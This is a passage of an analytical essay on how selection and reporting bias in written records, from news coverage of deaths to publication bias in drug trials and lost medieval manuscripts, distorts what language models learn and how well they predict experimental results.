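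But this explanation also describes a form of selection. About half of the people alive in 1916 were women, so if writers had given every person the same number of sentences, the year could not have predicted the pronoun, whatever work people did. Text about 1916 mentions so many men because writers wrote more about the front than about the home. Adding Wikipedia biographies of women would help if the cause is that fewer women get pages, but it would do little if the cause is that writers prefer to write about battles.

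English writers long used "he" for a person of either sex, so a model might link early dates with "he" even if its corpus covered men and women equally. I doubt this explains much here. Wikipedia's editors have been writing only since 2001, after that usage had declined. The pronouns in a biography also refer to a particular person, yet the model tuned on biographies had the steepest slope for dates. A direct count of men and women by birth year in the training text would still be better evidence than a tuned model.

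McMilin tried to isolate selection by comparing BERT and RoBERTa on the names of Reddit forums, ordered by the share of their commenters who said they were women. RoBERTa's training text included pages that Reddit users had linked to, while BERT's did not, so only RoBERTa should reflect any selection by Reddit's communities. As expected, the correlation for female pronouns was higher in RoBERTa (0.34) than in BERT (0.05).

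The design is sensible, but the evidence is weak, and McMilin asks for more robust testing. Many of the names, such as "nfl", are not neutral to begin with. BERT may have learned little about others, such as "pcmasterrace", in which case its flat line would reflect only that lack of training.

### Later models and other records

The newest model McMilin tested was GPT-4 Turbo Preview, queried in February 2024, so current models may not have the same slopes. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) asked ten more recent models for stories about people in 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only five. The median share of men was below 20 per cent for every model, compared with 47 per cent in American labour statistics. These results don't rule out a slope by date, since a model could write mostly about women for 2001 and somewhat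 less so for 1801. Repeating the stories with dates in the prompts would show whether it does.

The same structure appears in police records, which contain only the people whom officers stopped. McMilin cites work on these records by Dean Knox and colleagues. If officers stop members of a minority on weaker grounds, race and behavior both affect who enters the record, and comparing how officers treated the people they stopped can understate discrimination. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) treats the problem as general. In its causal diagram, selection in the training data links the particular events that a question mentions to the answer, though this is a modelling assumption and not a measurement of any corpus.

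Recent models may be able to allow for a collider when a prompt describes it. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested "explaining away", the inference that if one cause accounts for an effect, another possible cause becomes less likely. Most models made this inference more strongly than people did, and asking them to reason step by step strengthened it in many cases. But those questions described the causes and the effect, whereas a prompt about a teenager in 1801 includes nothing to indicate that Wikipedia's choice of subjects is related to the pronoun.

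## What people write about compared with what happens

Researchers can use the selection formula to undo a distortion only if they know the reporting rates. To estimate a reporting rate, they have to count how often something happens and how often people write about it. Several groups have made such comparisons without using a language model.

Gordon and Van Durme took their word counts from a table of short phrases that Google compiled around 2006 from about a trillion words of web text.

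| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| inhaled | 984,613 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| exhaled | 168,985 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

The word "murdered" appears in text nearly four times as often as "breathed", although an adult takes about 20,000 breaths a day and most people never meet a murderer. Nearly everyone has eyes and a spleen, but phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eye" outnumber the matching phrases for the spleen by about 390 to one. People write "won the race" six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

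For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the word counts with American transport statistics for 2006. The last column here divides their number of mentions by their number of crashes.

| | Miles travelled per crash | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 79,746,988 | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

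Per mile, motorcycles crash about 650 times as often as planes, but the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. The mentions come from many years and countries, so only the ratios between rows mean much. Each plane crash gets about 2,700 times as many mentions as each motorcycle crash. That ratio is probably too high, because the count of 83 plane crashes seems to leave out small private planes. If the true count were 1,600, the ratio would still be about 140.

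### What a word count includes

People inhale as often as they exhale, yet "inhaled" is almost six times as common as "exhaled". People may write about breathing in mainly when there is something in the air, such as smoke. But "inhaled" is also an adjective, as in "inhaled steroids", and the count includes both uses. The count for "murdered" has similar problems, since it presumably includes crime novels, figurative uses about football teams that lost badly, and many reports of the same killing.

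Gordon and Van Durme also used Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims such as "a person may breathe". Idioms and titles caused problems. "When pigs fly" produced the claim that pigs may fly, and repeated mentions of the film *True Lies* produced the claim that lies may be true. Song lyrics copied across the web add more repetition. Gordon and Van Durme suggest counting each distinct sentence once instead of counting every copy.

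The method of counting can reverse a result. In Knext's claims, which came from books, news, Wikipedia and blogs, breathing appeared more often than murder, by 41,215 to 16,890, partly because the program discards any claim about murdering that doesn't mention a victim. But the gap for lateness was wider in Knext, with 31,168 claims that a person was late and 14 that a person was on time, compared with a ratio of fifteen to one in the web counts.

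Repetition is not a good guide to truth either. When people rated 480 of Knext's claims, those the program had found at least twice were rated higher than those it had found once, but further repetition made little difference. However, Knext found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and only 126 of the reverse.

### Why people leave things out

Grice's maxim of quantity, by which speakers leave out what listeners can assume, explains why people rarely write about breathing. It does not explain why they write more about plane crashes than motorcycle crashes, since both are news to whoever hears of them. Some subjects attract people however common they are, and Gordon and Van Durme explain the difference by people's wish to be interesting, which they consider more a psychological or social matter than a rule of language.

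From these two causes they derive five hypotheses:

1. The more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the point of a sentence. Nobody writes "I paid for the book and then I owned it." People do write "I crashed my car. It was totalled", because the car might have escaped with a dent.
2. The more people value something, the more likely they are to mention it, even when it is unsurprising. Someone describing a new acquaintance may well say that he has brown hair. Unusual hair still gets extra attention: "brown hair" appears only about one and a half times as often as "red hair".
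3. People leave out trivial facts even when they are rare, like the scratch on the arm.
4. The bias varies by genre. An encyclopedia, for example, covers different events from a novel.
5. Some basic knowledge hardly ever gets stated, because people learn it before they can speak or along with the words themselves. Nobody needs to read that people can't walk through walls, or that someone who dies is then dead.

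The first three hypotheses are hard to test together because, without a separate measure of value, they can explain almost any count after the fact. If people mention a common thing, a researcher can say they value it, and if they ignore a rare one, that it is trivial. The claim about genre is easier to check, by counting the same event in two kinds of text.

### Where the obvious leaves traces

Writers who never state an obvious fact may still rely on it. Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of sentence that reveal what the writer takes to be normal:

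| Sentence | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "Both my legs hurt." | A person normally has two legs |
| "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break." | Dropped glasses often break |
| "The tree had no branches." | Trees usually have branches |
| "I hadn't slept in days." | People normally sleep at least once a day |

The sentence about legs contains a presupposition, something the writer expects the reader to accept already. The sentences about the glass and the missed sleep report disappointed expectations, and the one about the tree is a denial, which would be pointless if most trees had no branches. Passing descriptions also help, since "the man I met yesterday" shows that people meet. Selection still affects all of these. For example, references to a "plane that crashed" far outnumber references to a "plane that landed".

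Gordon and Schubert (2012), in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, tried to estimate from text how often people do ordinary things. Direct statements of frequency were of limited use, because people tend to write "daily" about surprising things, such as clashes between students and security forces. So their program also searched for complaints about going without something ("hasn't slept in two days") and for mentions of the last or next occasion ("walked the dog yesterday"). It sorted the matches into five intervals, from hourly to yearly.

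Some people exaggerate and write that they haven't slept in weeks, so when the program processed the complaints, it started from the shortest interval and moved to the next only if that one had at least two thirds as many matches. Where different kinds of wording pointed to very different intervals, it used the more frequent one.

Two judges rated 200 of the results, such as that a person who drives taxis regularly does so daily or several times a week, on a scale from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). The average rating was about 2.5, halfway between leaning towards agreement and being unsure. Answering "daily" for everything scored worse, at 3.1 from one judge and 3.5 from the other. The traces therefore contain some information, but the test compared the program with people's impressions, not with measured frequencies. The results also cover only people who do an activity at all, so they could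 show how often taxi drivers drive but not how many people drive taxis.

### Causes of death in the news

Deaths allow a much better comparison, because American officials assign each one a single main cause. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), from the research website Our World in Data, compared 15 causes, which accounted for 76 per cent of American deaths in 2023, with that year's articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 per cent of the deaths from these 15 causes but got 7 per cent of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together got more than half. Coverage was similar across the three outlets despite their different politics.

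In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. Heart disease accounted for 29 per cent of deaths but 2.8 per cent of coverage. Homicide therefore got roughly 450 times as much coverage per death as heart disease.

Isch's *Death in the news* found a smaller ratio, of about 100. It compared deaths from 14 risks with articles from several major American publishers between 1999 and 2020, and found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and one for every three homicides. The two counts used different years, outlets and search terms, and these choices matter a good deal. *Perceptions of control over different causes of death* cites an earlier analysis by Ritchie and Roser in which cancer got 13 to 14 per cent of the coverage, compared with about 4 per cent in the *New York Times* in the 2025 study. The direction of the bias is well established,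 but none of these ratios is a constant that can be used to correct for it.

Acisu (2025) documents the 2025 method under the same title as the article, which helps explain some of the numbers. The method counted an article only if it used the search terms more than once, and this rule often removed half the matches or more. Many of the discarded articles were obituaries that gave a cause of death without discussing it. Excluding them makes sense for measuring what the news discusses, but language models train on obituaries too, so the gap between cancer and homicide may be smaller in a training corpus.

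The search terms for homicide included "assault" and "shooting", which many victims survive. The terms for accidents covered crashes, fires and drownings but not falls, which kill many older people. Accidents' share of coverage in the *New York Times* (9.7 per cent) was close to their share of deaths (7.8 per cent), but this may only be because too many articles about crashes made up for too few about falls.

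The figure for terrorism is the most extreme and the least reliable. Terrorism's share of coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths, but the deaths were the 16 that occurred in the United States, while the articles also covered terrorism in foreign conflicts, including the 2023 Hamas attack on Israel. The choice of newspapers matters less. When Acisu repeated the search on more than 200 American news sources, cancer and COVID-19 got somewhat more coverage and terrorism slightly less, but the overall pattern was similar.

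Researchers had documented this bias by 1978. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, revisits a study from that year in which Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues compared a local newspaper's coverage of 41 causes of death with national figures. Homicide was 23 per cent less common than suicide, but the newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often, or about twelve times as often per death. The newspaper never mentioned 19 of the causes, including diabetes and breast cancer.

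Pachur also asked whether people's beliefs follow the news. The media over-represented dramatic causes of death in American, German and Swiss data, although the Swiss data came from participants' memories of media coverage rather than a count of text. But people reliably overestimated deaths from these causes only in the American data from 1978. Further analyses suggest that people judge frequencies from deaths in their own social circle. Language models have no social circle, so this finding gives little reason to expect them to resist the bias, though their training data does contain mortality tables.

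Coverage is also a poor guide to changes in the number of deaths, which Isch found accounted for only about 2 per cent of the changes in coverage. Articles on dramatic risks often discussed policies, while those on chronic illness concentrated on what individuals could do, such as exercising or losing weight.

Even among deaths from the same cause, some get more attention than others. Taylor and Sorenson (2002), in *The nature of newspaper coverage of homicide*, cite earlier findings that newspapers are more likely to cover killings by strangers. A reader who corrected for the number of homicide stories could therefore still have the wrong idea of a typical homicide.

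Fiction has biases of its own, as Gordon and Van Durme's hypothesis about genre would predict. Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *Misrepresentation of Overall and By-Gender Mortality Causes in Film*, classified more than 68,000 film deaths listed on a fan-written website. Among the characters whose gender they could classify, 2,382 died by suicide and 648 died of heart disease. In the United States in 2021, heart disease killed fourteen times as many people as suicide. Women made up 40 per cent of the film suicides and 20 per cent of the real ones. Fans chose which deaths to list, so some of the difference may reflect their interests rather than screenwriters'.

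### How well anyone knows the true frequency

All these comparisons need a reliable count of events, and even official death records depend on how someone classifies each death. A smoker who dies of heart disease could count under heart disease or under tobacco. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, by Pilar and colleagues (2020), uses underlying causes such as tobacco. Tobacco caused nearly 16 per cent of American deaths in 2017 and got about 169,000 media mentions a year, the fewest of any cause in the study. Motor vehicles caused under 1 per cent and got about 982,000. Across all the causes, a cause's rank by deaths was almost unrelated to its rank by media mentions (rank correlation −0.02).

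Aviation authorities investigate crashes with unusual care, but their records have gaps too. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset that combines many countries' accident records, cites an industry finding that 43 per cent of the commercial accidents classified for 2018–2023 had no published final report. That percentage covers only accidents the classifiers knew about. Authorities often depend on staff to report less serious incidents, and fear of blame discourages them from doing so.

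Reporting also changes over time, so the number of reports may rise even when the number of events does not. *Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data* (2026) warns that an increase in reported damage from extreme weather may come from new reporting habits.

Nobody keeps even an incomplete record of most of what people do. Hugs are obviously more common than murders, so Gordon and Van Durme could safely call it a distortion that "murdered" appears nearly five times as often as "hugged". But without a count of hugs, they could not work out how large the distortion was.

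## Published findings and the missing failures

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a nearly complete record of clinical trials of new drugs. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of all its Phase II and III trials, which test whether the drug works. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it begins, so it can tell if a company leaves out a failed trial or changes what it set out to measure. Researchers can compare these files with medical journals to see what the journals are missing.

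Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Publication bias is the greater chance of publication for studies with positive or striking results. One study compared published reports of antidepressant trials with the FDA's reviews. The FDA considered 38 of 74 trials (51 per cent) successful, but 48 of the 51 trials in published reports (94 per cent) appeared successful. The study could not determine whether companies and researchers had failed to submit the missing reports or journals had rejected them.

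The drugs also looked stronger in the journals. The usual measure of strength is the standardized effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' scores vary. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, an inflation of 32 per cent.

### How a filter on results raises the average

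Suppose a drug lowers a symptom score by 2 points on average, and ten teams test it. Because each team recruits different patients, the teams find reductions of −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 points. In trials of this size, a result has to reach about 4 points to be statistically significant, meaning that a drug with no effect would produce a difference that large in fewer than one trial in twenty.

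| What journals publish | Average reduction a reader sees |
|---|---|
| All ten trials | 2.0 |
| The significant trials and a quarter of the others | 2.9 |
| Only the significant trials | 4.5 |
| Only the significant trials, with four times as many patients in each | 2.6 |

In the last row, the extra patients halve both the spread of the results and the threshold for significance. Six of the ten trials now reach significance, and their average is closer to the true value.

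Journals could be entirely wrong about a drug that does nothing. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes the worst case imagined by Robert Rosenthal, who coined the term "file drawer problem" in 1979. The journals contain only the 5 per cent of studies that found an effect by chance, and the rest stay in researchers' file drawers.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update also called *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, found less bias in 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files. Of the trials that the FDA did not consider positive, journals accurately reported 47 per cent, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs (4 of 37 trials in the update, slightly different from the 3 of 36 above). Turner and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to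 rules requiring companies to register trials and report results. But the median newer trial had three times as many patients as the median older one, and as the example shows, larger trials leave less room for inflation even when reporting is no more honest.

The remaining bias came from two of the four drugs. Journals published vilazodone's two successful trials but none of its five failed ones. For desvenlafaxine, journals published two unsuccessful trials only as a combined analysis, which used a different method of handling patients who dropped out and reached a significant result. The abstract highlighted that result, while the separate, non-significant results began on the fifth page of the results section. Abstracts are often free to read when the full paper is not, so a crawler might copy the favorable summary and miss the rest.

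Published trials do not always show signs that others are missing. One common check is a funnel plot, which charts each study's effect against its precision. If small unsuccessful studies are missing, one side of the plot looks empty. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* reported no asymmetry in the funnel plots for the 12 older drugs, even though 60 per cent of the sertraline trials and 67 per cent of the bupropion trials were unpublished. With only about four published trials per drug, any asymmetry would have been hard to see.

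Some information about the failures gets into text by other routes. The FDA publishes its reviews online, and a later review article called the five vilazodone trials "astonishingly unfavorable". A language model could learn from such sources to discount the journals. But training alone does little to make it discount them when it continues an abstract, because most published abstracts report success.

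### Success stories

Publication bias hides failed studies. Survivorship bias, the distortion from seeing only the cases that lasted or succeeded, affects accounts of firms, careers and methods. Founders of bankrupt firms are rarely asked for their memoirs, actors who gave up are rarely interviewed about their careers, and laboratories write up the technique that finally worked.

Suppose 100 firms each put all their money into one product, and another 100 spread theirs over several. Ten of the single-product firms earn 50 million dollars each and the other 90 close with nothing, for an average of 5 million. Every firm in the second group earns 8 million. If business writers interview only the firms that still exist, they will find that the single-product firms earned 50 million each. A language model trained on those interviews could learn that relying on one product is the better strategy,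 even if every interview is truthful.

The FDA's antidepressant trial data contain a measured case of survivorship bias among doses. When Turner and colleagues (2022) included a broad range of doses of the four newer drugs, the effect size was 0.24. When they kept only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, it rose to 0.33. The FDA chooses doses according to how well they did in these trials, so a dose that did well by luck was more likely to be approved and kept in the narrower analysis.

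The approved doses may also actually work better, and a patient taking one has little interest in doses her doctor would never prescribe. But the same trials were used to select the doses and measure their effect, so 0.33 is probably somewhat too high even for her. The journals also reported 0.33 for these doses, so a comparison limited to approved doses would have found no reporting bias.

The FDA's files are also a selected record, because the researchers took them from approval packages, which exist only for drugs that won approval. Including the antidepressants that companies tested and abandoned would probably lower the average effect further.

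### Asking a predictor how an experiment will turn out

Researchers now use language models, which learn from this literature, to predict the results of experiments. Some ask a model directly for a forecast. Others have it simulate many participants, then give some of them the treatment and compare their answers with those of the rest.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used the second method in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). They had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments, which had measured 476 treatment effects on 105,165 people. Predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in the model's training data, the correlation was 0.90.

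Those figures are impressive, but they do not show that the predicted effects were the right size. A model that predicted effects of 4, 8 and 12 points when the true effects were 1, 2 and 3 would have a perfect correlation. The same limitation applies to the correlations in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), which were 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts of one large experiment, 0.87 for those of 119 experts, and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's.

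Many other tests score a model only on whether it correctly predicts an effect's direction or statistical significance. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers. Predictions were less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The papers were already published, so some of the results could have been in a model's training data.

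Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 in place of people. An earlier version, summarized in *The AI interviewer*, used GPT-4 on 154 experiments. The model reproduced 76 per cent of main effects but only 47 per cent of interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, and it distorted effect sizes.

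Experiments that found nothing are a particularly useful test, because a model that has learned a bias toward positive results should produce effects for them anyway. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) included such experiments in its simulation of 133 published findings about media. It counted a positive finding as replicated if the simulation gave a significant result in the same direction, and a null finding as replicated if the result was not significant. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a review, the simulations reproduced most of the main findings. A weakness of the criterion for null findings is that smaller differences count as significant when a researcher simulates more participants, so a model could pass with 50 simulated people and fail with 5,000.

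BrainBench, a well-known neuroscience test, may reward publication bias. Introduced in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), it presents a model with two versions of an abstract, the original and one with an altered result. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) explains that the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, counts as the model's choice. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports that models scored 81.4 per cent and human experts 63.4 per cent.

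The originals in BrainBench came from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, so the correct answer was always a result that a journal had accepted. A model that simply favored publishable results might therefore score higher. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* found that models trained on reversed text also did very well on the test, and concluded that language models learn patterns in any input they get. Success on the test therefore does not require human-like reading, but it does show that published results follow patterns a model can learn.

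The newest models do better on a stricter test. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans of economic experiments and compared their forecasts with results first released after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its average error was 0.098 standard deviations, compared with 0.122 from always predicting the average effect in the other papers. Ideally, 80 per cent of results would have fallen within a model's stated range, and for five of the six models, between 75 and 83 per cent did.

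Vivalt also measured how well the forecasts matched the size of effects. When two forecasts from Opus 4.8, Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra differed by 1 standard deviation, the reported effects differed by 0.86 to 0.90 on average. The models therefore exaggerated differences between effects by about 11 to 16 per cent, much less than one would expect if they had absorbed the worst of the published literature.

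### Why simulated effects might be too large

A model could exaggerate effects because it has learned publication bias. It would then exaggerate them both when forecasting results and when simulating participants, most of all in fields where failed studies rarely appear. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), a model's direct predictions of effects were on average 13.2 times as large as the effects in its own simulated experiments. A learned tendency to predict that experiments work could explain the gap, but the study had no human participants to compare against, so the simulated effects may equally have been too small.

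Another possible cause is that simulated people are too alike. Suppose a treatment raises real people's scores by 2 points and the standard deviation is 10, which gives an effect size of 0.2. If simulated people also improve by 2 points but have a standard deviation of only 5, the effect size doubles to 0.4, even though the model got the improvement right. The smaller spread also makes a trivial difference more likely to reach significance, which could produce false effects in simulations of studies that found none. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) named this lack of variation in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, after testing GPT-3.5 on material from Many Labs 2, a large replication project.

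In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments, which improved predictions even for studies outside that set. Unlike published averages, individual responses show how much people differ. But a model may also learn other things from them, such as how people respond to particular questions, so the improvement does not show that lack of variation was the main problem.

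*LLMs in the Lab* compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity on two kinds of experiment. All three got the direction of the effects right, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size and Perplexity came closest to the human data. Their developers draw on much the same scientific literature, so publication bias alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the models. The models may still differ in how far post-training or instructions correct for that bias.

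Memorization is a poor explanation for simulated effects that are larger than the published ones, since a model that had memorized a paper perfectly would reproduce the published effect size. But it can explain why a simulation matches an inflated published result when a later replication finds a smaller effect. This matters for *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), which proposes using models to aid replication, because a model that has memorized the original claim could wrongly support it.

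Rewording an experiment can reveal some of this reliance on familiar material. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) made small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning, and found that models' responses then differed notably from people's. This was true even of CENTAUR, a model tuned on responses from psychological studies. But a model could fail this test either by relying on memory or by misreading the new wording. Hewitt's unpublished studies and Vivalt's recent ones are better evidence that models can predict results they were not trained on.

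To separate the three explanations, researchers would need experiments that finished after the model's training and reported every planned result. Registered Reports are a possible source, because journals review the question and methods and make a preliminary decision on publication before the researchers run the study. Turner and colleagues (2022) put the number of journals offering them at over 300. Researchers could then ask the model both to forecast each experiment and to simulate it, and compare its answers with the human data:

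| Finding | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The average difference is right, but simulated people vary too little | Lack of variation |
| The model exaggerates the average difference in new studies, whether it forecasts or simulates | Learned publication bias |
| The model matches old papers, including those that fail to replicate, but does poorly on new studies | Memorized papers |

More than one of these could be true at once. To confirm that a model has learned publication bias, researchers could also train two otherwise identical models, adding the missing failures to the training data of only one, and check whether that one exaggerates less.

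*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) used part of this design. It repeated five experiments with the people the model simulated. If a simulation disagreed with a published result, the new human data could show whether the original study or the simulation was wrong. But five experiments are too few to tell how publication bias varies between fields.

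None of these studies ran the full comparison, though Vivalt came closest. The study asked for forecasts in the experiment's own units where possible and scaled them by the variation among real people, so a lack of variation among simulated people could not inflate them. It also excluded papers whose results had appeared before the models' training data ended. The remaining exaggeration could come from learned publication bias or from ordinary forecasting errors.

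The results Vivalt used for scoring were also subject to selection. Two models prepared 14,103 questions from the study plans, but only 5,307 could be matched to results in the papers. Many of the unmatched questions may have been too detailed for any paper to cover. But if researchers also left out planned outcomes that showed little effect, the forecasts would look more accurate than they were, because the test would be missing cases in which the models predicted too large an effect.

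## Which periods the written record covers

Most people in earlier centuries could not write, much of what the others wrote has been lost, and libraries have scanned only part of what survives. Nobody kept a file that could fill these gaps, as the FDA did when it kept companies' reports on their failed antidepressant trials.

*Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) documents an open corpus of 242 billion tokens from Harvard Library's collections. Its count by century covers about 730,000 volumes:

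| Century of publication | Volumes | Share of these volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1600 | 133 | 0.02% |
| 1600s | 751 | 0.1% |
| 1700s | 13,232 | 1.8% |
| 1800s | 470,468 | 64.5% |
| 1900s | 243,977 | 33.4% |
| 2000s | 1,043 | 0.1% |

More volumes come from the 1820s than from all the centuries before 1800. Printing with movable type began in Europe around 1450, but books stayed expensive and had few readers until schooling and cheaper printing spread in the nineteenth century.

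The decline after 1900 has more to do with copyright law. Works published before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States, so the training text for the historical model talkie ends in 1930 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that publishing habits and copyright together make historical text most plentiful in the century before that cutoff. Free text becomes abundant again only with the web, nearly all of which dates from the mid-1990s or later. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, but current models train on several times as much, mostly from the web.

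A model also learns less from an old page than from a modern one, because a machine has to transcribe the old page from a scan. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning rules raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts.

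### Lost manuscripts

Before printing, a story survived only if one of its handwritten copies did. Bookbinders cut up old parchment to strengthen the spines of new books, and one fragment of a medieval tale was used to stiffen a bishop's mitre. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much of medieval Europe's heroic and chivalric fiction, such as the romances about King Arthur, has disappeared.

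They borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed:

1. Treat each work as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. The record contains 799 works in 3,648 manuscripts.
2. Count the works that survive in exactly one manuscript (326) and in exactly two (143).
3. Square the first number and divide by twice the second. This gives about 372 works with no known manuscript.
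4. Add these to the 799. About 1,170 works once existed, of which 68 per cent survive.

If many works survive in a single copy, others probably did not survive at all. Suppose each work has an average of λ surviving manuscripts, with the actual number varying by chance. The expected shares of works with zero, one and two survivors are then e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. The share with no survivors therefore equals the square of the share with one, divided by twice the share with two. The true loss may be greater, because this formula underestimates it if some works were more likely to survive than others.

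An extension of the method estimates that about 40,600 manuscripts once existed, of which 9 per cent survive. About 81 per cent of Irish works survive, compared with 54 per cent of French and 39 per cent of English ones. Many French works existed in only a few copies, so losing a manuscript more often meant losing the whole work, while Irish scribes had spread their copying more evenly across works.

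Rao could count unseen families because he knew from a law of inheritance how many to expect. Here, the numbers of works that survive in one copy and in two allow a similar estimate of how many works were lost, but they don't show what those works contained. The surviving works are also unlikely to be typical, since popular stories had more copies and so a better chance of survival. Older estimates from library catalogues suggest that about 20 per cent of luxury manuscripts survived, compared with 7 per cent of ordinary ones. The figures for works cover only one kind of fiction in six languages, so they give no survival rate for letters or household accounts.

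### One copy of every book

Researchers often trace social change by counting words in Google Books, which covers about 6 per cent of all books published over several centuries, according to *Diachronic semantic change in language is constrained by how people use*. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, warned against treating these counts as a measure of popularity. The collection in effect holds one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than a novel that sold fifty copies. A single prolific author can noticeably raise the frequency of a phrase even if hardly anyone reads their books. Deduplicating a training corpus has much the same effect.

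The mix of books changes too. Pechenick and colleagues observed that the proportion of academic writing surged. Suppose scientists use the word "hypothesis" 100 times per million words and everyone else uses it once per million. If scientists' writing grows from 10 to 30 per cent of the collection, the word becomes nearly three times as frequent, rising from 10.9 to 30.7 per million, even though no writer uses it more often. Someone reading the trend line might conclude that society had become more scientific. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* lists other causes of such shifts, including Google's criteria for selecting books, library policies and the popularity of genres.

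One precaution is to look for the same trend in another source, as that study did with the *New York Times*. Another is to use a corpus with the same balance of genres in every decade, such as the 400-million-word Corpus of Historical American English. But this hides real changes in what people liked to read, so it suits research on how novelists' language changed better than research on what the public read.

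### Writing about the past and writing from it

A text's date can differ from the date of the events it describes. An encyclopedia article on the Great Exhibition of 1851 and a student's essay on Victorian factories are both about the 1850s, but their authors were born more than a century later. Since general-purpose corpora consist mostly of recent writing, much of what a predictor learns about 1850 probably comes from such authors. (McMilin's biographies of people born in 1801 were an example.)

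People who write about a period later know how it turned out. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) compares a modern model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed. Later writers also mention different details than people at the time did. If people leave out what readers can assume, as Gordon and Van Durme argue, a modern writer describing 1850 will mention corsets and carriages but skip whatever has stayed the same.

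Models exaggerate the differences between past and present. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that showing a contemporary model samples of period prose did not make it write in period style. By late 2026, when a user asked GPT-6 Astra for a text from 1884, an automated judge usually dated the result to within four years of 1884. But Underwood, Qiu and colleagues noticed that recent models filled the dialogue of nineteenth-century novels with misplaced "thees" and "thous" and sometimes made female characters excessively pious. Training on later descriptions of the period could cause this, but so could a prompt that asks for an old-fashioned voice.

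### Dating a model's knowledge

Developers usually announce a cutoff date for a model's training text. This date differs from the effective cutoff even for ordinary modern models, as Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913*, citing *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024). One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so a corpus contains little about the last few months before its cutoff.

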